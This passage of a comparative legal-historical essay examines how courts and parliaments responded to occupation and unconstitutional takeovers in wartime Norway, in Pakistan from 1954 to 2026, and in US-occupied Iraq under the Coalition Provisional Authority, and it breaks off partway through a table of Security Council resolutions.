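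The board members defended themselves in an account that the Storting published earlier in 1946. The sharpest dispute was over whether they had received a warning from the Supreme Court. Early in the June talks, the court had given its opinion that deposing the king would breach the constitution, and Berg was supposed to pass this on to the board. Nilssen firmly denied that the board had received it, and asked for a trial before the impeachment court to clear himself and his colleagues. Svensk Tidskrift concluded that Berg evidently had delivered the opinion, though only orally, and that the board was responsible for its conduct in either case. The Labour Party's *Beretning 9. april-25. september 1940* (1945) says that the committee behind it tried not to judge individual members wherever their conduct was in dispute.

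Sørensen is more sympathetic to the board than the commission is, and sees it as trying to save democratic institutions from a purely Nazi regime. He thinks the board expected the Germans to keep to an agreement because Norwegians had settled their conflicts with Sweden by compromise in 1814 and 1905. But the Germans treated the June terms as provisional and kept asking for more Nasjonal Samling seats on the council.

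This explains why the board negotiated, but it does little to show that negotiating protected the Storting. Terboven could quote the board's concessions, and when he repeated his claim about the two-thirds majority in May 1941, he cited a declaration by the board as proof. He did not gain parliament's authority because parliament never met, even though the board had agreed in June 1940 to call it.

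Two points count in the board's favour. The talks may have prolonged the pause that the commission valued, since the Administrative Council may have lasted until late September only because the Germans still hoped for a settlement. When the board finally refused, Terboven's ministers also had to take office without a mandate from parliament. But the board could have refused in June, on the constitutional grounds that the king gave in July.

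### The minister and the judges

Sverre Riisnæs, the new minister of justice, first tried to capture the courts through their lay members, whose terms ran out at the end of 1940. On 14 November he gave himself the power to extend those terms individually and to add people of his choice to the lists.

The justices of the Supreme Court protested to his ministry. They also told Terboven that the international law of war gave an occupier no power to legislate in this way, and that reviewing his ministers' actions was their responsibility. The Germans soon argued that the war in Norway was over and that the Hague rules therefore no longer limited them.

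Terboven replied in writing that Norwegian courts could not review the legality of measures issued by the occupation authorities or on their behalf. Riisnæs responded on 6 December by lowering the retirement age for judges and other civil servants from seventy to sixty-five, while allowing himself to keep individuals on for longer. From sixty-five, a judge would therefore hold office only as long as the minister wished. Riisnæs had drawn on President Franklin Roosevelt's unsuccessful 1937 plan to appoint additional justices to the United States Supreme Court.

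All the justices signed a letter on 9 December asking Riisnæs to withdraw the new retirement rule. Three days later they resigned. They wrote that they could not accept Terboven's position on judicial review "without acting in contradiction with our duties". An article on the Supreme Court of Norway's website cites both the ban on review and the retirement rule as reasons for the resignation.

Riisnæs dismissed the eight of the eighteen justices who were over the new age limit. He summoned the other ten to the ministry one at a time, but none agreed to stay. The Germans did not punish any of the eighteen, although only the older eight received a state pension.

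### What resigning achieved

Collective resignation has the drawback of emptying the institution. Riisnæs's decree allowed him to remove only eight justices, less than a majority of the court. When the other ten also left, he could fill every seat. He had been looking for new judges since late November, before he issued the decree, so he intended to change the court whatever the justices did.

If the old justices had stayed, they would have worked under a ban on reviewing the occupier's orders. Graver suggests, while calling it speculation, that they would have had to accept the ban and would then have behaved much as their successors did.

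France offers a partial comparison, because its highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, remained in office under the collaborating Vichy government. Its members swore an oath to Pétain in 1941. Marc Olivier Baruch, writing in the same volume as Graver, reports that from 1942 the Conseil overturned fewer than ten of the hundreds of decisions dismissing civil servants on racial or political grounds. After the war, one of its members portrayed it as a bulwark against the regime. Its record suggests that judges who stay to limit the damage may achieve very little. But the Conseil worked for a French government with a claim to legality, so its record cannot show what the Norwegian justices could have achieved.

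Graver finds that the resignation strengthened the general view of Quisling's regime as illegitimate. It also made recruitment to the new court difficult. Probably more than eighteen people declined a seat, though some of them joined later. The court never had more than eleven members at a time.

The protest was largely confined to the Supreme Court. Berg advised other judges to stay in their posts, and with few exceptions they did so without questioning the authority of the occupier or the new Supreme Court.

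### The substitute court

Eight new justices began work on 4 January 1941 under Jacob Mohr, until then a judge of the Oslo city court. Fifteen people served in total over the next four years. All but one belonged to Nasjonal Samling or soon joined it, and most had never been judges. They kept the old court's building, staff and name.

The bar association at first urged lawyers to stay away from the new court, but within a few months the court was hearing cases normally. It received 276 new cases in 1941 and 304 in 1942, compared with 283 in 1940. Litigants needed someone to decide their disputes about contracts, tenancies and paternity, whatever they thought of the judges. In one of the court's first cases, two justices wanted to abandon an established line of decisions, but the majority kept to it, and following the old court's precedents became the norm.

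The new justices did what Riisnæs asked on the question that had driven out their predecessors. He wrote to them about a price-control case and asked for a general ruling that courts should not interfere with the occupier's regulations. In a long judgment, they held that courts could not review the occupier's view of what public order and safety required. In January 1942, as Quisling was about to form a national government, they advised him in an opinion that they saw "no decisive constitutional case" against it. They also raised the penalty for evading forced labour from a fine to thirty days in prison, though some lower courts went on imposing fines.

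At other times the justices disappointed the regime. In 1941 Quisling wanted a ruling that the Storting had ceased to exist because its term had ended without an election. After two days of discussion, the justices concluded that the Storting could extend its own term until an election was possible, and the minister withdrew the request. They also upheld a mild sentence for a Jewish shopkeeper in Tromsø whom the authorities had charged with selling clothes to German soldiers without ration coupons. The Germans then arrested him and closed his shop. A few months later the court was lenient again in two similar cases.

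Graver found no evidence that the authorities tried to influence the court's judgments in individual cases, and he argues that the habits and expectations of judicial office kept these judges close to ordinary law. He treats the court as a court in the usual Western sense. That description is fair for most of its work, but the court's ordinary character depended on other courts handling the political cases. German military courts and an SS court tried Norwegians accused of resistance, and a People's Court of party members dealt with other political offences. The regime could therefore tolerate an independent Supreme Court for matters such as tenancy disputes, especially since the court had agreed not to review the regime's orders.

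### After the liberation

The Storting met again on 14 June 1945 and declared that it was resuming the session it had broken off at Elverum. The authorization therefore expired under its own terms. In August a member of the Storting's committee on foreign and constitutional affairs reminded colleagues that the authorization applied only while parliament was not sitting, and that they had never voted on it (Stortinget, *Den utvidede utenriks- og konstitusjonskomite*, 1945). The Supreme Court upheld measures that the cabinet had taken under the authorization during the war.

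The surviving justices had returned to the Supreme Court shortly after the German surrender, and new appointees replaced the five who had died. Prosecutors charged all the surviving members of the substitute court with treason and collaboration. An appeal court with three professional and four lay judges tried the facts. Points of law went to the Supreme Court, so the restored justices ruled on the guilt of the people who had replaced them.

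The leading case was Mohr's (Norwegian law reports, 1946, p. 1139). The Supreme Court unanimously found him guilty of both charges. It held that by accepting the post he had helped to replace the lawful judges with willing tools of Quisling and the Germans. Mohr received a life sentence and died in prison in 1951. The others received sentences of six to fifteen years, and most were pardoned and free by 1952.

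The Supreme Court convicted the substitute judges for taking office and for their 1942 opinion supporting Quisling's government, which made them accomplices in his treason. It did not punish them for deciding cases. The prosecution had also charged them over the judgment on judicial review, but the Supreme Court did not treat that as a separate crime and left the legal question open. Graver thinks it had good reason to avoid the subject, because the substitute court's answer was closer to accepted international law than the position the old justices had resigned over.

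A post-war restitution statute allowed parties to ask the ordinary Supreme Court to overturn decisions by National Socialist judges, but only a few did so, and most of those failed. The substitute court's routine decisions therefore remained valid in practice, which protected people who had relied on them in good faith.

Officially, the replacement court's rulings have no force as sources of law, although lower courts and legal scholars have sometimes cited them. Editors left them out of the case indexes and later out of the electronic database, and the record of Norway's Supreme Court judges omits the fifteen who served on the replacement court. When a historian writing the Supreme Court's history in 2000 proposed a chapter on the wartime years, the judge on the steering committee demanded that the project end.

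## Pakistan, 1954 to 2009: courts that approved replacements, then voided one

Pakistan's highest court ruled on six takeovers of government or of the courts between 1955 and 2009. It upheld five while the ruler responsible was still in power, and condemned the other only after the ruler had lost power. In the last takeover, in 2007, the ruler replaced the judges themselves, and their replacements approved it. The removed judges returned in 2009 and reversed that approval.

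### A missing signature

Pakistan became independent in 1947 as a Dominion, a self-governing state under the British Crown. It kept this status, with a Governor-General acting for the monarch, until its first republican constitution in 1956 (Malagodi 2019). A Constituent Assembly served as the federal legislature while drafting a constitution. In 1954 the assembly restricted the Governor-General's power to appoint ministers. On 24 October the Governor-General, Ghulam Muhammad, declared an emergency, announced that the assembly had lost the people's confidence and could no longer function, and formed a new cabinet.

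The assembly's president, Tamizuddin Khan, sued in the Sind Chief Court. According to *The Role of Judiciary*, a law journal article, he sought a writ of mandamus to stop the government from enforcing the proclamation or obstructing his work, and a writ of quo warranto requiring the new ministers to show by what right they held office. The court's power to issue writs came from section 223-A of the Government of India Act 1935, the interim constitution. The assembly had added that section only months earlier.

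Khan won in February 1955. The judges held that the Governor-General had no power to dissolve the assembly and that its constitutional laws did not need his assent.

The government appealed to the Federal Court, then Pakistan's highest, which reversed the decision in March without ruling on the dissolution. According to the headnote reproduced by syedirfanhyder (2023), the court held that the assembly acted as the Dominion's legislature even when it made constitutional law, and that the Governor-General was part of that legislature. Section 223-A therefore needed his assent, which it had never received, so the Chief Court had no power to issue the writs. Justice Alvin Robert Cornelius dissented.

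The ruling affected much more than Khan's case. Under the assembly's rules, constitutional laws were complete once its president signed and published them, so dozens of other laws also lacked assent. The Governor-General tried to revive them by ordinance, but in April the Federal Court held that he could not make constitutional law alone. Pakistan had no assembly to repair the laws that the judges had invalidated, because the Governor-General had dissolved it.

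### The 1955 opinion on necessity

The Governor-General then asked the Federal Court for an advisory opinion. Chief Justice Muhammad Munir found no written rule that solved the problem, so he turned to the common law. He relied on a maxim of the medieval jurist Bracton, that necessity makes lawful what is otherwise unlawful, and on Lord Mansfield's directions to a jury in the eighteenth-century trial of officials who had deposed the governor of Madras. He concluded from these that the head of state had the power to act outside the law when this was indispensable to prevent the state's collapse.

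In May 1955, a majority of the court let the Governor-General treat the laws as valid until a new constituent assembly could decide on them. The majority also accepted that he had been entitled to dissolve the old assembly, which had produced no constitution in seven years, but required him to call another. He did, and the provincial legislatures elected it within weeks. Its constitution took effect in March 1956.

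Munir stated the doctrine narrowly, to cover a temporary measure until a named body took over. But the members of the dissolved assembly had no right to return, and later rulers could cite the opinion as a precedent for acting first and asking judges for approval afterwards.

### Dosso: obedience as a source of law

On 7 October 1958 President Iskander Mirza abrogated the new constitution, dissolved the national and provincial legislatures and put the army chief, General Ayub Khan, in charge of martial law. The Supreme Court, which had succeeded the Federal Court, was about to hear *State v. Dosso*. A council of elders had convicted Dosso of murder under a colonial frontier regulation, and a high court had found that the procedure violated the constitution's guarantee of equality. The government had appealed, and the Supreme Court now had to decide whether that guarantee still existed.

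Munir answered that a regime is lawful because people obey it and it faces no rival. He took this idea, called effectiveness, from Hans Kelsen, the jurist who had criticised the Prussian judgment of 1932. In Kelsen's theory, each legal rule gets its validity from a higher rule, and the chain ends in a basic norm that jurists must presuppose, namely that people ought to follow the constitution. If a revolution succeeds and people obey the new rulers, jurists can make sense of the new orders only by presupposing a new basic norm. Munir concluded that a successful coup was a recognised legal way of changing a constitution. The old guarantee therefore no longer applied, so Dosso lost.

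The doctrine of effectiveness gives a ruler far more freedom than the doctrine of necessity. Necessity excuses a breach of a constitution that remains in force, so judges can still ask whether the breach was needed and when it will end. Under *Dosso*, there was no longer a constitution to breach, and the court set no conditions on the rulers.

The judges also had less than three weeks of evidence that the regime was being obeyed. Ayub forced Mirza out on 27 October, the day of the judgment. Their reasoning protected Ayub just as well, because it depended only on who was being obeyed.

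### Asma Jilani: condemning a ruler who had gone

Ayub resigned in March 1969 and handed power to the army chief, General Yahya Khan, although under Ayub's own 1962 constitution the speaker of the National Assembly should have taken over. Yahya abrogated that constitution and ruled under martial law until December 1971, when Pakistan lost its eastern half in a war. Asma Jilani challenged her father's detention under one of Yahya's martial law regulations.

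In April 1972 the Supreme Court overruled *Dosso* and called Yahya a usurper. Chief Justice Hamoodur Rahman reasoned that Munir had misused Kelsen, who had described how jurists come to regard a legal order as valid and had not offered judges a rule for deciding cases. If obedience alone made a legal order valid, anyone with enough force could make law.

The judges could not, however, treat three years of government acts as if they had never happened. They condoned completed transactions, as well as acts that a lawful government could have taken, acts for the people's good, and acts needed for the ordinary running of the state. They refused to condone anything meant to entrench the usurper. Rahman insisted on the word "condonation" because the acts remained unlawful.

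In 1955 the court had used necessity to authorise a ruler to act, but in 1972 it used the doctrine to protect people from the consequences of what a ruler had already done. The 1972 ruling carried little risk for the court because Yahya was already out of power. Article 6 of the 1973 constitution made it high treason to abrogate or subvert the constitution by force. Judges in Rhodesia, Grenada and Fiji also had to choose between effectiveness and necessity after unlawful changes of government.

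### Nusrat Bhutto: necessity on a promise

General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq overthrew Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto on 5 July 1977, after months of unrest over a disputed election, and promised a new vote in October. He detained Bhutto in September. When Chief Justice Yaqub Ali agreed to hear a petition from Bhutto's wife, Nusrat, Zia removed him by cancelling the extension of his term. The other judges took a new oath that left out the promise to defend the constitution.

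The court ruled in November under a new chief justice, Anwarul Haq. It rejected the doctrine of effectiveness and returned to the doctrine of necessity. It held that the 1973 constitution remained the supreme law and that the crisis justified Zia's rule as a temporary deviation from it. Zia could do whatever the constitution would have allowed a lawful government to do, and could even amend it. In return, the judges expected him to hold free elections as soon as possible, and they kept the power to review his acts.

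The judges set no date for elections and relied partly on Zia's pledge to keep his rule brief. He had already broken his first promise, to hold an election in October. He cancelled another election in 1979 and held none until 1985, when candidates had to stand without party affiliation. In 1981 he ended judicial review of his acts and required judges to take another oath. Chief Justice Anwarul Haq, who had approved Zia's rule, refused the oath and lost his office.

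### Zafar Ali Shah: a deadline

General Pervez Musharraf took power on 12 October 1999, suspended the national and provincial legislatures and put the constitution in abeyance. In January 2000, before the Supreme Court could hear the challenge to his coup, he too required judges to take a new oath. Chief Justice Saeeduzzaman Siddiqui and five colleagues refused and lost their seats.

In May, twelve judges, all of whom had taken the oath, upheld the coup on grounds of necessity, but they set tighter limits than their predecessors had in 1977. They gave Musharraf three years from the date of the coup to hold elections. He could amend the constitution only where it offered no solution to the problems he had declared, and he could not alter its federal and parliamentary character or the independence of the judiciary.

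Musharraf held elections in October 2002, two days before the court's deadline. By then he had extended his presidency in a referendum and issued the Legal Framework Order, which gave the president power to dissolve the National Assembly. He also remained head of the army. The judges had set a deadline for elections, which are easier to verify than an end to military rule.

### The oath of 3 November 2007

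In March 2007 Musharraf suspended Chief Justice Iftikhar Muhammad Chaudhry. Lawyers across the country boycotted the courts and marched in his support, and in July the Supreme Court reinstated him. By autumn eleven judges were considering whether Musharraf could stand for president while still serving as army chief.

On 3 November Musharraf declared an emergency, citing terrorist attacks and accusing judges of obstructing the government's response. He signed the proclamation as army chief, an office with no power to suspend the constitution. Two further orders set out provisional rules of government and a new judicial oath. Chaudhry later wrote the court's order, published in Dawn as *Text of Supreme Court judgment* (2009). In it he said that Musharraf had undeniably acted to stop the eleven judges from ruling on his eligibility. Chaudhry was not a neutral witness, but Musharraf left the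 other institutions in place, which fits Chaudhry's account better than it fits an emergency about terrorism.

The oath bypassed the judges' protection against removal. Under Article 209 of the constitution, the government could remove a superior judge only after an inquiry by the Supreme Judicial Council, a body of senior judges. An oath order requires no charge or hearing. It makes swearing a condition of staying in office, so a judge who refuses appears to have left by choice. The ruler also decides whom to invite to swear, and can exclude judges who might have been willing.

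That evening Chaudhry and six colleagues ordered the government not to act against the judiciary and told all superior judges not to take the oath. Court officials faxed the order to them. Sixty-one judges then lost their posts, because they refused the oath or because nobody offered it to them. Chaudhry's order gives these numbers:

| Court | Judges on 3 November | Put out of office | Remaining |
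|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court | 18 | 13 | 5 |
| Lahore High Court | 31 | 18 | 13 |
| Sindh High Court | 28 | 24 | 4 |
| Peshawar High Court | 13 | 6 | 7 |
| Balochistan High Court | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 95 | 61 | 34 |

Nearly two thirds of the judges no longer sat, but five lawfully appointed Supreme Court judges remained. Musharraf therefore did not have to build a court entirely from outsiders, as the minister in Norway had to after all eighteen justices left. One of the five, Abdul Hameed Dogar, took an oath as chief justice the same day, although Chaudhry had not resigned and no inquiry had removed him. New appointees filled the other seats.

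On 6 November eight judges of Dogar's court set aside the order that Chaudhry's bench had issued three days earlier. Ten judges dismissed the petition on Musharraf's eligibility. On 23 November seven judges upheld the emergency in a case brought by Tikka Iqbal Muhammad Khan, on the principle that the people's safety is the supreme law. In February 2008 thirteen judges refused to review that decision. Chaudhry saw the use of thirteen judges as an attempt to outweigh the twelve who had decided the Zafar Ali Shah case.

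### Sixteen months

The emergency ended on 15 December 2007, but the removed judges stayed out of office, and several spent months under house arrest. Lawyers refused to appear before Dogar's court and kept protesting. Musharraf's allies lost the election of 18 February 2008, and he resigned in August.

Earlier parliaments had passed constitutional amendments to validate what Zia and Musharraf had done. The parliament elected in 2008 passed none for the November emergency, so the emergency's validity depended entirely on the judgment of Dogar's court.

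The new government gave some of the removed judges new appointments but kept Chaudhry out. In March 2009 lawyers and the opposition leader Nawaz Sharif began a mass march to Islamabad. Before they arrived, Prime Minister Yousaf Raza Gilani announced that Chaudhry would return when Dogar reached retirement age later that month. Chaudhry resumed office on 22 March. The chief justice of the Sindh High Court told local lawyers that the judiciary owed its restoration to their struggle, as Dawn reported in *Lawyer's struggle behind restoration of judiciary* (2009). No court had ordered Chaudhry's return, so the government could present it as its own decision and leave open whether Dogar's appointment had been legal.

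### The judgment of 31 July 2009

The Sindh High Court Bar Association brought that question to the Supreme Court, and fourteen judges under Chaudhry ruled on it on 31 July. The Daily Star's *Pakistan Supreme Court response to petition against former officials* (2009) describes them as unanimous. They declared void the November proclamation, the provisional rules, the oath order, Musharraf's constitutional amendments and the two judgments upholding the emergency. In law, the removed judges had never left office and the chief justice's post had never fallen vacant.

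Under the ruling, Dogar had never been chief justice. The constitution required the president to consult the chief justice before appointing superior court judges, so every appointment made on Dogar's advice was also void. According to *Judicial Activism or Democratic Consolidation*, an article critical of the ruling, 110 judges lost their jobs at once. Dawn's *SHC working strength drops to nine* (2009) reported that the number of working judges at the Sindh High Court fell from 36 to nine, with six others still on its list but without cases for the following week. The ruling also abolished the Islamabad High Court, which Musharraf had created by decree, though the judges invited the authorities to set one up lawfully.

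They saved a great deal, however:

- Ordinary judgments by the unlawfully appointed judges remained binding. This is de facto validity, which treats the routine acts of an unlawful body as binding to protect people who relied on them. The court took the principle from one of its own decisions of 1998.
- Dogar's administrative and financial acts stood, and so did oaths that others had taken before him. One of these was the oath of Pakistan's new president, Asif Ali Zardari.
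- The 2008 election and the government it produced were unaffected.
- Musharraf had made a set of temporary ordinances permanent. They lost that status, but parliament had 120 days from the judgment to approve them, and the provincial assemblies had 90.

The court had accepted the same distinction in 1972, but now applied it more strictly. It protected litigants and the elected government, but not the substitute judges' tenure or their approval of the takeover.

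The consequences for judges depended on when they were appointed. Those appointed on Dogar's advice left immediately, although anyone promoted from a lower court could return to it. Judges who were already in office on 3 November and had sworn the oath in defiance of Chaudhry's order had valid appointments. The court therefore referred them for disciplinary proceedings under Article 209, a procedure Musharraf had denied their colleagues. A new clause in the judges' code of conduct made it misconduct to support an unconstitutional ruler in any way. JURIST (2009) dates the court's full reasons to October.

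### Judges in their own cause

The bar association had argued that Dogar could not uphold the emergency because he owed his position to it, and nobody may judge his own case. The same objection applies to the bench that heard the association's case, because Chaudhry presided over the question of whether he had ever stopped being chief justice, and most of the other judges had lost their posts in 2007.

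Their best answer is that Pakistan had no disinterested judges of the same rank. Those who had sworn the oath or joined under Dogar had an equal interest in the opposite result. The government had also restored Chaudhry four months earlier, so he did not need the judgment to get his job back.

That answer is convincing on the emergency, since no reading of the constitution let an army chief suspend it and dismiss judges. It is weaker on the 110 appointees. The bar association's petition named only five respondents, so nearly all the appointees lost their seats in a case they were not party to. The ruling also struck down a 2008 law that would have enlarged the Supreme Court from 17 judges to 30, making room for both dismissed judges and appointees. The court had a reasonable legal ground for doing so, because only one house of parliament had passed the law.

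Chaudhry's own past strengthened the objection. He had sworn Musharraf's oath in 2000 and was one of the twelve judges who upheld the 1999 coup. In 2007, unlike in 2000, a court order had expressly barred judges from taking such an oath. But the 2009 judgment imposed no consequences on anyone for taking the 2000 oath.

Critics also worried about how the restored judges would use their popularity. *Judicial Activism or Democratic Consolidation* found it unclear what the judges intended to do with the power they were acquiring. Courting The Law's *How the Lawyers' Movement Reshaped the SHCBA Verdict* says Chaudhry then presided over an unprecedented number of cases the court had opened on its own initiative. In 2012 his court removed Gilani, the prime minister who had restored him, after convicting Gilani of contempt.

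### The bar of 2010

In April 2010 parliament tried to stop courts from approving another takeover. The *Constitution (Eighteenth Amendment) Act, 2010* widened high treason to include suspending the constitution or holding it in abeyance, as Zia and Musharraf had done, and collaborating in such acts. Under a new clause, Article 6(2A), no court, "including the Supreme Court and a High Court", may validate such an act. The amendment also declared that the Legal Framework Order of 2002 had been made without lawful authority.

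Article 6(2A) bars courts from approving a coup on grounds of necessity or effectiveness. It leaves room for de facto validity, because judges can protect a tenant or a pensioner without approving the regime. But it works only if judges regard the constitution as binding and are still in office. The treason clause of 1973 did not stop the court from upholding Zia's coup four years later. A general who suspends the constitution also suspends Article 6(2A), and he can use a new oath to remove the judges before they apply it.

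The clause may still deter judges from taking a new oath, since a judge who takes one now risks prosecution as a collaborator if the regime falls. A special court convicted Musharraf of high treason in 2019 over the 2007 emergency and sentenced him to death in his absence. The Lahore High Court annulled the proceedings weeks later. The Supreme Court restored the conviction in 2024, almost a year after his death.

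### The 27th Amendment

Parliament passed the next major change, the 26th Amendment, in October 2024, without an emergency. The amendment moved constitutional cases to special benches of the Supreme Court, let a parliamentary committee choose the chief justice from the three most senior judges, and ended the judges' majority on the commission that selects judges. Tripathi and Kumar report in *The Story of the 26th Amendment* (2024) that supporters saw it as a long-overdue assertion of parliament's supremacy, while critics feared political control of appointments.

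The 27th Amendment of 13 November 2025 went further by creating a Federal Constitutional Court. The text in The Gazette of Pakistan's *Constitution (Twenty-seventh Amendment) Act, 2025* (2025) contains these changes:

- The new court took over the Supreme Court's constitutional cases, including pending ones, and its rulings on law bind the Supreme Court.
- The president appointed its first chief justice on the prime minister's advice. He appointed the first group of judges the same way, after the prime minister had consulted that chief justice.
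- A Supreme Court judge who declines a seat on the new court counts as having retired. So does a high court judge who declines a seat on either court.
- The president can transfer a high court judge without the judge's consent, on the selection commission's recommendation. A judge who refuses stops hearing cases and faces disciplinary proceedings.
- No court may question a constitutional amendment on any ground.

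Like the oath orders, the retirement and transfer rules make a judge's refusal grounds for losing office. They are narrower, because a judge who refuses a transfer at least gets a disciplinary process, and neither rule demands loyalty to a ruler.

The amendment's stated purpose, according to The News' *27th Amendment from CPE lens*, was to have specialists decide constitutional cases and leave the Supreme Court free for civil and criminal appeals, as in Germany, Italy and Turkey. The government also wanted to curb judges who had intruded on politics. Defence Minister Khawaja Asif reminded parliament of the rulings that had disqualified Nawaz Sharif from office. When two Supreme Court judges resigned in protest, Asif said they had discovered their consciences only when they lost their monopoly, Dawn's *Khawaja Asif assails SC judges for stepping down* reported.

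One of the two, Mansoor Ali Shah, wrote in his resignation letter that the amendment "subjugates the judiciary to executive control". The International Commission of Jurists' *Pakistan* (2025), a statement issued on the day the amendment passed, objected mainly to how judges are appointed. Only five of the thirteen members of the body that chooses judges for the two top courts are themselves judges, and at least two of those five would initially owe their places on the new court to the prime minister. The statement also criticised the lack of criteria for transferring judges.

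A year later, the International Commission of Jurists' *New report finds effective "judicial capture" in Pakistan* (2026) concluded that the two amendments amounted to "judicial capture". It accepts part of the government's case, including that appointments had lacked transparency and that courts had at times overstepped, but argues that the amendments fixed none of this and that public frustration served as a pretext for control. A separate constitutional court is a respectable design in itself, but Pakistan's prime minister chose the judges who would review his own government. In Germany, the two houses of parliament elect the constitutional judges by two-thirds majorities, which normally requires agreement with the opposition.

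Parliament followed the amendment procedure. The National Assembly approved the bill by 234 votes to four, according to Such TV's *President Zardari signs 27th Constitutional Amendment into law after Parliament's approval*. Critics dispute how far the vote expressed public consent, and Dawn's *27th Amendment*, a hostile legal analysis, describes the parliament as widely perceived to be unrepresentative.

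The amendment kept the 2010 bar and extended it to the new court. It also gave lifelong immunity from criminal proceedings to anyone holding the rank of field marshal, as the army chief now does. As written, that immunity covers treason, so a court could refuse to validate a coup by such an officer but could not try him for it.

Opponents of the amendment have few places to challenge it. In August 2026 the Supreme Court refused to accept a petition against it, according to an Urdu-language report by Express News (2026). Constitutional cases now go to the new court, which the amendment created and which has no jurisdiction to question the amendment. Malik reported in *FCC puts CJ in charge of bench formation* (2026) that the new court's rules let its chief justice decide which judges hear a case and how many sit on a larger bench.

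According to Pakistan Link's *ICJ Report Sees 'Judicial Capture' in Pakistan* (2026), the jurists' report calls the amendments a decisive break with the judicial independence built after 2009, but notes that they changed the constitution rather than overtly removing judges. That makes the 2009 reinstatement hard to repeat. Chaudhry and his colleagues could return because they had never lawfully lost their seats, but nobody dismissed the Supreme Court judges of 2025. Some moved to the new court, two resigned, and the others stayed on a court with fewer powers.

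## Iraq, 2003 to 2004: an occupier's appointed council with United Nations backing

The United States and Britain, which invaded Iraq in March 2003, turned to the United Nations Security Council for approval, whereas Pakistan's generals had turned to their own judges. In May the occupying authority abolished Iraq's parliament, army and security services, and in July it installed a Governing Council of 25 Iraqis. The Security Council welcomed the Governing Council in August and raised its status in October, but an American administrator could block the Governing Council's decisions until the occupation ended in June 2004. In its last months, the occupying authority created or rebuilt three bodies to oversee future Iraqi governments.

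### An authority of uncertain origin

The Coalition Provisional Authority (CPA) governed Iraq from May 2003 to 28 June 2004. L. Paul Bremer, an American diplomat, ran it and reported to the US secretary of defense. The CPA's first regulation gave Bremer sole power to issue regulations and orders, which overrode existing Iraqi law.

The question of who created the CPA was never settled. *The Coalition Provisional Authority (CPA)* (Halchin 2005), a Congressional Research Service report, gives three explanations. President George W. Bush may have created it by a directive that remains secret. Several government documents attributed its creation to Resolution 1483, which the Security Council adopted on 22 May 2003. In April 2005, Justice Department lawyers told a court that General Tommy Franks, the commander of the invasion, had created it under the laws of war. This last explanation is consistent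 with a letter of 8 May 2003 in which the American and British ambassadors told the Security Council that their governments had created the CPA "through the Commander of Coalition Forces".

Uncertainty about the CPA's legal status made it harder to review. When a telecommunications consortium challenged the CPA's mobile phone licences before the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, army lawyers replied that the CPA was not a federal agency. The office dismissed the challenge without deciding whether it was. Yet Congress had described the CPA as an entity of the US government when it voted $18.6 billion for Iraq's reconstruction. Custer Battles, a contractor accused of defrauding the CPA, later used the army's argument to claim that the American law against false claims did not apply.

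Resolution 1483 did not resolve this. The Security Council passed it by 14 votes to none, with Syria absent, according to the copy of *Security Council resolution 1483* (2003) on the website al-bab. It recognised the United States and Britain as occupying powers, with authority and obligations under international law, and called them jointly "the Authority". Halchin quotes a former head of US procurement policy, who concluded that the resolution "noted and recognized, but did not establish CPA".

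Bremer's first regulation cited Resolution 1483 as a source of his powers but was dated 16 May, six days before the Security Council adopted the resolution. According to GJPI, a legal research project on Iraq, the official gazette printed the same text in June with the date changed to 23 May.

### What Order 2 dissolved

Order 2, of 23 May, is best known for disbanding the Iraqi army, but it also dissolved the ministries of defence and information, the intelligence services, the special security courts, the National Assembly, and the Revolutionary Command Council, through which Saddam Hussein had legislated (Coalition Provisional Authority, 2003, annex).

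Bremer had explained his plan in a memo of 19 May, copied to senior Pentagon officials. He wrote that the bodies on the list "were the core of the Saddam system" and that Iraqis needed proof that the old rulers would not return. He spared the interior ministry for the time being because it ran the police, the customs service and the sewer system. The memo dealt almost entirely with security forces and gave no separate reason for abolishing the parliament.

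The National Assembly had never been much of a check, because under Saddam the authorities vetted its candidates and the Revolutionary Command Council could legislate without it. Dissolving both still removed every Iraqi body with a formal claim to make law, so Bremer became the only legislator. The German occupiers of Norway had spent a summer seeking a mandate from the existing parliament, but a mandate from Iraq's assembly would have meant little.

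The annex ended by dissolving every organisation subordinate to those it listed. This seems to have included the Board of Supreme Audit, Iraq's state auditor since the 1920s, which the annex does not name. CASI's *Coalition Provisional Authority*, a summary of the CPA's orders by the Campaign Against Sanctions on Iraq, lists the board among the bodies Order 2 dissolved and records that Order 34 reinstated it in September. Iraq therefore had no lawful state auditor for nearly four months, while a foreign administrator controlled its public money.

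The ordinary courts stayed open, but Bremer took control of who sat in them. In June 2003 he appointed a committee of three Iraqi and three foreign lawyers to investigate judges and prosecutors, with the power to remove and replace them. The committee's legal basis was open to question, because an occupant's right to remove officials does not expressly extend to judges. In September Bremer re-established an Iraqi Council of Judges to nominate and promote judges and investigate complaints against them.

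### Choosing the 25

Bremer at first wanted an Iraqi body that would only advise him. The Iraqi parties that had opposed Saddam from exile or from the Kurdish north objected, as did Sergio Vieira de Mello, the UN's special representative in Baghdad, who pressed for a body with some executive power. These parties, Vieira de Mello and the CPA chose the council's members through weeks of bargaining, without a public vote, and the CPA had the final say. The members were thirteen Shia Arabs, five Sunni Arabs, five Kurds, a Turkmen and an Assyrian Christian, and three of them were women.

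On 13 July, Bremer issued Regulation 6, which "recognized" the Governing Council as the principal body of an Iraqi interim administration. The verb suggested that Iraqis had formed the council themselves. The regulation required the council and the CPA to "consult and coordinate" on all matters of temporary government, without stating what would happen if they disagreed. According to CASI, the council's resolutions had no real legal force until Bremer agreed to them.

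Within that limit the council had some influence. It appointed ministers and a committee to prepare for a constitution, and Bremer turned its proposal for a ministry of displacement and migration into an order. He also delegated two sensitive subjects to it:

- The council could set up a special tribunal for crimes committed under the old government. In any dispute between the CPA and the council or the tribunal, the CPA's decision would prevail.
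- It took over the removal of Baath Party members from public jobs. A guidance paper released with papers of the Coalition Provisional Authority required it to consult the CPA before any decision with financial or security implications.

The best-known clash was over the council's Resolution 137 of December 2003, which would have replaced Iraq's civil family law with Islamic law. Bremer refused to approve it, and the council withdrew it in February 2004 after protests by women's groups. Bremer's veto protected rights that many Iraqis wanted to keep, but it also confirmed that the council could not make law without his approval.

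Serving on the council was dangerous. Gunmen fatally wounded Akila al-Hashimi, one of its three female members, in September 2003, and a bomb killed Ezzedine Salim in May 2004 while he held the rotating presidency.

### What the Security Council endorsed

The four resolutions used progressively stronger words about Iraqi government:

| Resolution | What the Security Council did | Who governed |
|---|---|---|
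| 1483, 22 May 2003 | It "supports the formation" of an Iraqi interim administration | The CPA |
| 1500, 14 August 2003 | It "welcomes the establishment" of the "broadly representative" Governing Council | The CPA |
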